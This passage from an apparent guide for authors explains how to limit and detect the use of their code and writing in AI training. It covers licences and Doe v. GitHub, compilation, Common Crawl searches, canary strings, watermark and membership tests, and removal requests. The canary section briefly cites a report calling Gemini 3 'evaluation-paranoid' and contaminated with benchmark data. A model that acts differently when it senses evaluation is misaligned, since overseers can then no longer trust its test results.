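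Leaving cloning open doesn't protect the code. A scraper that switches to `git clone` puts much less load on the server but still gets every file and commit. That suits kernel.org, where Ryabitsev encourages people to clone the repositories and mainly objects to the load. An author who objects to training itself would also have to restrict cloning, which in practice means making the repository private.

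### What open-source licences require

Most open-source licences let people copy, change and redistribute code on certain conditions. A common condition is attribution, which *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) explains as including the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. Short licences such as MIT require little else. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code under the same licence. The AGPL extends this requirement to anyone who lets others use a modified version over a network.

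These conditions are easiest to apply when a model reproduces a substantial piece of someone's code. A programmer who distributes that piece may have to include the notice and, if the code is copyleft, release the source of the program containing it. GitHub's terms make Copilot users responsible for checking whether a suggestion needs a licence, although users often can't tell where a suggestion came from.

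It is much less clear what the licences require of the model's developer. Supporters of applying copyleft to models argue that a model able to reproduce code contains a copy of it, so anyone who distributes the model should follow the code's licence. Opponents reply that a model mostly records statistical patterns, and that a licence can't impose conditions on a use that copyright law already permits.

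### Doe v GitHub

In the leading US case on this question, the courts have so far avoided answering it. In 2022, several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models had been trained on public GitHub repositories. They complained that Copilot and OpenAI's Codex could reproduce their code without its copyright notices and licence terms. They relied partly on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits deliberately removing or altering those notices and terms.

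In 2024, the trial judge dismissed the section 1202 claims because the programmers hadn't plausibly shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Breach of contract claims survived.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Writing for the court, Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But he concluded that Copilot doesn't remove a copyright notice, because it creates new code that never had one. By this reasoning, a coding assistant doesn't break section 1202 simply by leaving out an author's name.

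The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had stripped notices from the code before training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't properly raised it earlier. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Other programmers could still make the argument in a new case.

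The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a win for programmers and internet users because it stops a narrow rule from becoming a broad new source of liability (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, told Vaughan-Nichols that people could easily read too much into the ruling, since the court recognised that generated code may still infringe copyright.

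Two contract claims remain before the trial court. One concerns the open-source licences, so it could produce a clearer answer about attribution. For now, neither programmers nor AI companies can cite the case as authority on whether licence terms restrict training.

### Adding a clause against AI training

An author can write a licence that forbids AI training, but it wouldn't be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular people or fields of activity, such as AI training. This rule is meant to let anyone use the code without first checking whether the author approves of their work.

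Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora generally reject software whose license restricts AI training, and many companies won't use it. An author also can't add such a restriction to someone else's GPL code, because the GPL forbids further restrictions on the rights it grants. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a personal project that no other software depends on.

A licence clause forbidding AI training wouldn't bind GitHub, because authors who upload their own code separately give GitHub and Microsoft permission to train on it. Someone who uploads another person's code can't grant rights they don't own, but the original author would have to notice the copy and object.

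A licence can restrict AI training only if the developer needs the permission it grants. If training is fair use in the United States, or falls within the EU's text and data mining exception and the author hasn't opted out, the developer can copy the code without accepting the licence. A licence can't physically prevent copying, and an author who wants to enforce one has to find evidence and pay for a lawsuit.

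AI tools have also given people a new way around copyleft. DeVault (2026) objects to the use of a language model to rewrite chardet, a library that detects text encodings, to escape its copyleft terms. The original licence will apply to such rewrites if courts treat them as adaptations, but not if courts treat them as independent works. Careful developers can still check a licence to see what the author permits, and a licence can keep code out of datasets that are filtered by licence, such as The Stack.

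### Releasing only the compiled program

An author who doesn't need outside contributors can keep the source private and publish only a compiled program. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run and discards the comments. The author can also remove most of the names that explain what each part does. Builders of text and code datasets generally leave out compiled files, so the source should stay out of bulk collections unless someone leaks it.

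The protection depends on the programming language:

- **C, C++ and Rust** normally compile to machine instructions, which are difficult to read.
- **Java and C#** usually compile to an intermediate form that keeps many names and much of the program's structure. Existing tools can turn it back into readable code.
- **Python and JavaScript** programs usually reach users as source code. Tools can shorten the names in JavaScript and remove its comments, but the result is still text that a crawler can collect.

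Web developers should also check their releases for source maps, files that help with debugging and may contain the complete original code.

Recovering readable source code from machine instructions used to take skilled people months or years. As of 2026, AI agents can do much of this work, even for large commercial games. An agent can write a version of one function, compile it, compare the result with the original instructions and keep revising until they match. Because a computer can check each attempt, the agent can work for long periods without much human help.

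The reconstructed source lacks the original comments, tests and change history, and the agent has to guess many of the names. It can still reveal how the program works, so compiling a program no longer reliably protects a valuable algorithm from someone who specifically wants it.

An AI company collecting code in bulk has less reason to reconstruct a program's source, since it can clone millions of public repositories at almost no cost. The greater danger is that someone else will reconstruct the program and publish the result, which dataset builders can then collect like any other public code. The original author may be able to have the repository taken down, but would also have to look for forks.

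A licence that prohibits reverse engineering offers limited protection. EU law lets lawful users decompile a program when they need to make other software work with it, and a contract can't remove that right. Publishing only the compiled program also prevents users from fixing bugs or checking the source for security problems. If the program includes copyleft code, the author may have to provide the source anyway.

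Running the program on the author's own server protects the code better than distributing copies, because people use the program through a website and never receive the server code to decompile. They can still imitate what the program does, and any part that runs in their browser can still be copied. The author also has to pay for the server and keep it secure.

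## Detecting whether text was collected, and dealing with copies

Publishers can tell from server logs that a block worked, but not whether a model was trained on their text, because the developer may have used someone else's copy. They can search for copies in Common Crawl and in the training corpora that research groups have released. Commercial developers keep their corpora private, so most evidence of what those corpora contain has to come from how the models behave.

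### Searching for the text

Common Crawl is the best place to start because so many corpora derive from it. Its online Index Server asks for a crawl and an address. Entering `example.com/*` lists what that crawl recorded from the host, in entries like this shortened, invented one:

```
{"url": "https://example.com/essays/tides", "timestamp": "20251112093015",
 "status": "200", "filename": "crawl-data/CC-MAIN-2025-47/...",
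 "offset": "51730044", "length": "8123"}
```

The crawler fetched this essay on 12 November 2025, and status 200 means the server sent it. The last three fields give its location in the archive, which the owner can use to download this one page and see what the crawler received. The page would be hard to find without that location, because a single crawl can take up 50 to 80 terabytes and scatters each site's pages across thousands of files, as Archivarix's *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration* explains. For a paywalled article, downloading the stored copy is a good way to check whether it includes the ending.

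Each crawl has its own index, so the owner has to repeat the search for every crawl that ran while the page was online. Programmers can save time by querying Common Crawl's URL index, a table that covers many crawls.

A search often finds nothing, even for a site that admits every crawler. In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains, at least 5,533 of the 7,787 that responded were missing from Common Crawl's records for July to September 2026. A site missing from those records may still be in an older crawl.

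A search by address also misses copies on other sites, so the owner should search for the words themselves. Infini-gram, a free search engine from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, counts exact matches in open corpora such as C4 and Dolma. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts identical phrases next to each other, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

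The best phrases are eight to twelve words long and come from the middle of the text. They shouldn't contain quotation marks, dashes or accented letters, because corpus builders' software sometimes changes these. Searching for several phrases improves the chance of a match, since a corpus may hold only part of a page. Searching for the same phrases in quotation marks on an ordinary search engine will find mirrors that are still online.

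A match proves that the text is in that corpus, but not that a particular closed model trained on it.

### Canary strings

Canary strings became popular as a way to keep test questions out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks published in 2022, included a request that developers not train on them, followed by a unique identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, its makers wanted developers to filter out every document containing the identifier, so that a model's score would reflect ability and not memory.

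A dataset builder can do this in two lines of Python:

```
canaries = ["first-known-identifier", "second-known-identifier"]
kept = [doc for doc in documents if not any(c in doc.lower() for c in canaries)]
```

If the filter runs after text extraction, it may miss a string in the page's footer or in an HTML comment, because extraction may already have removed it. If the filter runs after the builder has split a long document into pieces, it removes only the piece that contains the string. Authors should therefore put the string in the main text and, for a project with several files, in every file.

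The builder also has to know which strings to look for. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench identifier in their own string, so that a filter for the older one catches them too. An author can do the same, but should add a second, private identifier for detection. A model could have learned the BIG-bench identifier from many other pages, so its appearance in a chatbot's answer would not show that the author's text was collected. The command `uuidgen` generates a new identifier on most Mac and Linux computers.

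When someone copies an essay to another site, any canary string in the text is copied too, but the original site's robots.txt rules don't apply to the copy. On a forum or code host where authors can't edit robots.txt, a canary string may be the only way they can signal that they don't want their work used for training.

An identifying string fails if the copy leaves it out. Someone who quotes three paragraphs of an essay, translates it or tidies it up for a mirror will probably drop the string without thinking about it. A PDF converter can also split the string across two lines, and a simple filter would then miss it.

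### Whether developers filter for them

Several models have learned the BIG-bench identifier. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 could reliably output the identifier and concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

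That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The identifier also appears in blog posts and discussions of canary strings, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions. The recitation does show that documents containing the string reached the training data, either because the developer doesn't filter for it or because the filter missed some.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter on canary strings and uses other methods to exclude benchmarks. In the comments, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not a canary string is nearby. The commenter considered this stronger than filtering on canary strings but would have preferred to do both.

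Google's method may well be better for a famous benchmark, but it doesn't help an essayist. The filter looks for known test questions, so adding a canary string to an essay won't cause the filter to remove it.

Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters on canary strings, which makes the identifier's appearance in Claude Opus 4.5 harder to explain. That model and Gemini 3 Pro both date from November 2025, and either company may have changed its methods since. Adding a string takes a minute, and developers who ignore it today could still use it to filter a later corpus, but an author can't rely on it when deciding what to publish.

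### Ranking a published string against unpublished ones

Asking a chatbot to recite a string is a crude test, because training can leave traces too weak for recitation. A statistical test can pick up some of these. It measures how predictable a model finds a string, using the model's loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the string, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it. A lower loss means a less surprising string. The test has four steps:

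1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length and keep the list private.
2. Pick one at random and put it in the published pages.
3. When a model comes out, calculate its loss on all 1,000 strings.
4. Sort the strings from lowest loss to highest and find the published one.

If the model never trained on the published string, it is equally likely to rank anywhere. Its chance of ranking third or better is 3 in 1,000, so third place gives *p* = 0.003. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule that if an author draws a string at random from *N* possibilities, independently of the model's training, the chance of a false alarm from a top-*k* ranking is at most *k*/*N*. They suggest that a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, which would give a billion possibilities.

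The result is convincing only if the author chose the string at random and the other 999 stayed private. Publishing a SHA-256 hash of the list and of the choice on the first day lets the author prove later that neither has changed. The author should also decide in advance which models to test, because someone who tests 20 models that never saw the string has about a 6% chance that at least one ranks it in the top three.

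The test requires the model's probabilities for text that the author supplies. Anyone can calculate these for an open model by downloading it. Commercial services usually return only the model's answer, or at most the probabilities for the words in that answer, so testing a closed model this way generally requires its developer's cooperation or a court order.

### How often the string has to appear

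A string that appears only once in the training data is rarely enough to show that a text was collected. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested strings that a publisher adds to a whole collection of documents. They trained small models on 100 million tokens of text, varying the length of the string and the number of documents that carried it. Detection became easier as more documents carried the string, but improved little beyond 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because the model's average loss varies less among long random strings than among short ones.

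Wei and colleagues tested whether this would work on a large model using BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and public training data. Some of the data came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and included posts containing hashes, which look like random strings. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. A blogger with 200 posts could reach that number by putting the same string in every post, but someone who published only one essay couldn't. A larger corpus makes a string harder to detect, unless the model also grows.

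Deduplication can remove repeated copies of the watermark. MinHash, which FineWeb's makers used, compares whole documents, so it would keep 200 different posts that share one string. Other pipelines look for repeated passages, as C4's makers did when they kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. If a builder removes repeated strings this way, a model may be trained on the watermark once instead of 200 times. However, a corpus like FineWeb may hold several copies of a post that stayed online for years.

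Random characters at the end of every post also look odd to readers. Wei and colleagues suggest hiding them in the page's code, but text extraction may remove them. Their other method replaces ordinary letters with Unicode lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers see no difference, but the model receives different tokens. The publisher randomly chooses the replacements for each word and uses them throughout the collection.

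A watermark that replaces ordinary letters with lookalike characters was almost as easy to detect, when placed in 256 documents, as a random string of 20 characters. But it can stop readers from finding a word with their browser's search, and may confuse search engines and screen readers. A corpus builder who converts the lookalikes back to ordinary letters removes the watermark.

Copyright traps, which Matthieu Meeus and colleagues proposed in 2024, are meant for an author with a single document. The author repeats an invented passage many times within it. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 100 repetitions made little difference. Long passages repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75, meaning a trap from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about three quarters of the time. Few authors would want that many copies of a passage in an essay, even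 if they were hidden from readers. Wei and colleagues object that the method involves no random choice, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Watermarks that read like ordinary text

Newer methods are designed to avoid strings that a filter could easily spot. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes passages that describe an invented thing and its attributes. The passages can express the same facts in different words, so the method doesn't depend on exact repetition. It also doesn't require probabilities, because someone can test the finished chatbot by asking about the attributes. The canary tokens that Seiden and colleagues used to trace chatbots' sources work in a similar way.

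Suppose an author invents a village and publishes a web page with ten facts about it, each picked at random from four options. A model with no information about the village has about a 0.35% chance of getting seven or more right in a multiple-choice test. The tester has to turn off web search, or the model could look up the page.

This is the only one of these tests that works well on a closed chatbot, but it requires the author to publish falsehoods. A fantasy writer can do that without misleading anyone, but a medical publisher shouldn't, and a historian would need to choose the falsehood carefully.

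*LexiMark* (2025) makes smaller changes. It replaces the words in a sentence that a language model has most trouble predicting with synonyms that are even harder to predict. Models tend to memorise these synonyms, and in its experiments the method detected training more accurately than the alternatives. The text contains no unusual characters or repeated passages, so a model builder has little to filter out. But writers who chose their words carefully may not want a program to replace them with rarer ones. An author who needs evidence for a court would also need to choose at random among several suitable synonyms, because a fixed choice leaves no other versions to compare it with.

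### Testing text that has no watermark

Most authors think of testing only after publication, when it is too late to add a random string. Membership inference attacks are meant to detect training on ordinary text, usually by checking whether the model's loss on that text is suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues argue that these attacks can't prove that a commercial model was trained on a given text, because nobody knows what the loss would have been if the developer had left the text out, and finding out would mean training the model again.

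Researchers have tried several substitutes, and each has a flaw. For example, they have compared the text with articles written after the model's training ended. But a model trained on data up to 2022 will predict an article about a 2022 hurricane better than one about a 2023 balloon, even if it was trained on neither. Carefully matching the two sets reduces this problem, but the resulting test detects little and applies to few texts.

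Authors could also compare a published article with an unpublished draft. This comparison is unreliable because other sites quote the published version, and the model may have learned those quotations. The model's developer can always offer an innocent explanation of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim output as evidence that a model was trained on a text, because a model is very unlikely to produce several paragraphs of an article by chance. The New York Times used such output in its lawsuit against OpenAI. An author can try to get such output by giving a model the first half of an essay and asking for the rest, with web search turned off. This will seldom work, because models mostly memorise texts that occur many times in their training data.

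Even when a model completes a text word for word, the match may not identify the source. In the research behind the slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), Liu and colleagues removed texts that a model could complete from its training data, retrained it from scratch, and found that it could still complete some of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping passages had remained in the data. A match therefore shows that a model learned an author's words, but they could have come from a mirror the author has never heard of.

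### What a negative result is worth

A positive result from a well-designed test is strong evidence, but a negative one means little. Suppose an author thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on their blog. The test would detect it only 20% of the time, perhaps because the string appears in few posts, and gives a false alarm 0.3% of the time. A positive result would raise the author's estimate to about 99%, while a negative one would lower it only to 45%. The 50% and 20% are invented, but they are generous for a small site.

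Text extraction may also have removed the string but kept the essay around it, and developers can train chatbots not to repeat strings that look like identifiers. A negative result applies only to the model tested, and a later model could train on an older copy of the essay.

### The Atlantic's investigation of Common Crawl

In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of paywalled news articles and that AI developers had trained on them. Reisner also wrote that Common Crawl appeared to have lied to publishers who had asked it to remove their work.

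Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, replied for the organization in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying and said that the crawler obeys robots.txt, doesn't log in to sites and doesn't go behind paywalls. The two accounts of the paywalls are compatible, because a script-based paywall sends the full article even to a crawler that makes no attempt to evade it, although the newspaper plainly means to charge for the article.

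Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times articles and had confirmed a separate request on behalf of Danish publishers, but The Atlantic found articles from both still available. Skrenta says Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

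A search of the index can therefore return "no captures" for an article that is still in the archive. Skrenta says that the search tools were never meant to confirm removals, and that nobody at Common Crawl claimed the process was instantaneous or complete. That may be true, but a publisher who was told that Common Crawl was removing its articles, and then found no captures, would naturally have concluded that they were gone. Common Crawl could also issue replacement files without the articles, though this would be expensive and would make it harder for researchers to reproduce work based on the originals.

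Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of Common Crawl's archive in April 2026. In the letter sent on their behalf, they also demanded that Common Crawl's terms prohibit AI uses, according to News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

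In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a letter telling it to stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it held. Tobitt reports that the trade body alleged Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said after long delays that the technical work would cost too much. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

### Asking for copies to be removed

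A removal request usually affects only what the public can see or download from then on, not copies that other people already have.

| Where the copy is | What to do | What success changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Write to its owner, then send a copyright notice to its host | That copy goes offline |
| Search engine | Add a `noindex` tag, or use the engine's removal tool | The page leaves the search results |
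| Wayback Machine | Email the Internet Archive | The public can no longer open the captures |
| Common Crawl | Refuse CCBot in robots.txt, then email a request | Later crawls leave the site out, and the index hides its pages |
| Dataset on a hosting site | Send the host a copyright notice, and use the dataset's own opt-out if it has one | New downloads stop, or the next version leaves the work out |

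A request should list exact URLs, show that the sender owns the work, and ask for a written answer. For a dataset, it helps to name the file and row where the text appears and to ask whether anyone has built other datasets from it.

Mirrors are worth dealing with first because crawlers can keep collecting text from them. Some mirror owners will agree to copy the original site's robots.txt rules, which keeps the mirror useful to readers. Many automatic mirrors take their text from a site's RSS feed. An author can limit the feed to each post's opening paragraph, but people who use a feed reader will then miss the rest.

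Google stopped offering readers its cached copies of pages in 2024, but search engines still store page text to index it, and they may also pass it on. The New York Times and several regional newspapers have accused Brave, which runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If the accusation is correct, a page can reach a training corpus through a search engine that its publisher allowed to crawl it.

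In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, to alert people who use its archive. One entry covers more than 900 news sites. Dataset builders can use the registry to remove listed sites from older crawls, but nothing forces them to check it.

### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive asks people who want captures excluded to give the addresses, the dates involved and the period when they controlled the site. It promises only to review the request, according to Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*. Some publishers have obtained exclusions. The Wayback Machine displays a message that the Des Moines Register's address "has been excluded", according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

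Far more publishers use robots.txt to ask the Archive to stop making new captures. Most of the news sites that Deck and Tameez found doing so are local, and many belong to five of the seven largest local newspaper companies in the United States. Some of their rules may have no effect, because many publishers disallow a crawler called `ia_archiver-web.archive.org`, a name that Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, says it doesn't use. The same publishers often list `archive.org_bot`, which Deck and Tameez also tracked.

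News organisations have restricted the Archive and, according to Fortune (2026), Reddit also barred the Wayback Machine in 2025 over similar concerns about AI.

Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* reproduces a Nieman Lab passage in which Robert Hahn of the Guardian explains the worry that AI companies want well-structured collections of text and that the Archive's API would be an obvious place to get them. Hahn considered the Wayback Machine's ordinary pages "less risky". The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the Guardian worked with the Archive on limits instead of simply blocking it.

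Graham calls the publishers' reasoning unfounded, because the Archive can save a page and still control who downloads it in bulk. That is a good argument against a total block if the controls work. EFF adds that the Archive isn't building commercial AI systems itself.

Other journalists may lose the most. Deck and Tameez quote a petition in which the editor of a newsletter in New York State wrote that covering an area with few surviving newspapers meant relying heavily on old articles from defunct ones. But Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, told Deck and Tameez that protecting intellectual property matters more for publishers as their profits shrink.

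An individual author usually has more to lose than to gain from excluding a site from the Wayback Machine, because its captures can help prove when a refusal first appeared. The exclusion also doesn't affect Common Crawl. Archivarix, which restores lost websites, recommends Common Crawl as a source for sites that the Wayback Machine no longer shows.

### Why a later opt-out can't reach a trained model

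Deleting a document from a corpus is easy, but a trained model has no separate entry to delete. Training changes the model's parameters in a long series of small steps:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* ∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ stands for all the parameters at step *t*, *x*ₜ for the batch of text used in that step, and *η* for the step size. The gradient ∇*L* shows how to change each parameter to make that text more predictable, so one essay can alter billions of parameters very slightly.

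Reversing that one step later wouldn't remove the essay's influence. Every step after it started from parameters that the essay had already changed, so the later changes would have been slightly different without it. Removing the influence completely requires training again from a point before the model saw the essay. Zhang and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for a large model, so a developer is unlikely to do it for one blogger.

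Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, train the finished model further so that it stops producing certain material. This can stop a chatbot from reciting a passage. But researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed material with a little extra training, and it is hard to remove one text without making the model worse on related subjects. A developer can also filter the passage out of the chatbot's answers, which hides it without changing the model.

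A late opt-out mainly affects models that developers haven't trained yet, and it may not fully protect a text even from those. Suppose an author publishes an essay in 2022 and refuses all training crawlers in 2026. A developer can still build a corpus in 2027 from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2022 to 2025, which contain the essay and predate the refusal. If the developer also trains on text written by an older model, some of what that model learned from the essay may carry over.

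Developers can apply an opt-out to pages they collected before it was made. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* describes an experiment that left out sites that had opted out by January 2025, including their older pages. An author who opts out late can request the same treatment through a developer's contact point for copyright complaints. The request should give the date of the opt-out and ask whether it applies to pages collected earlier.
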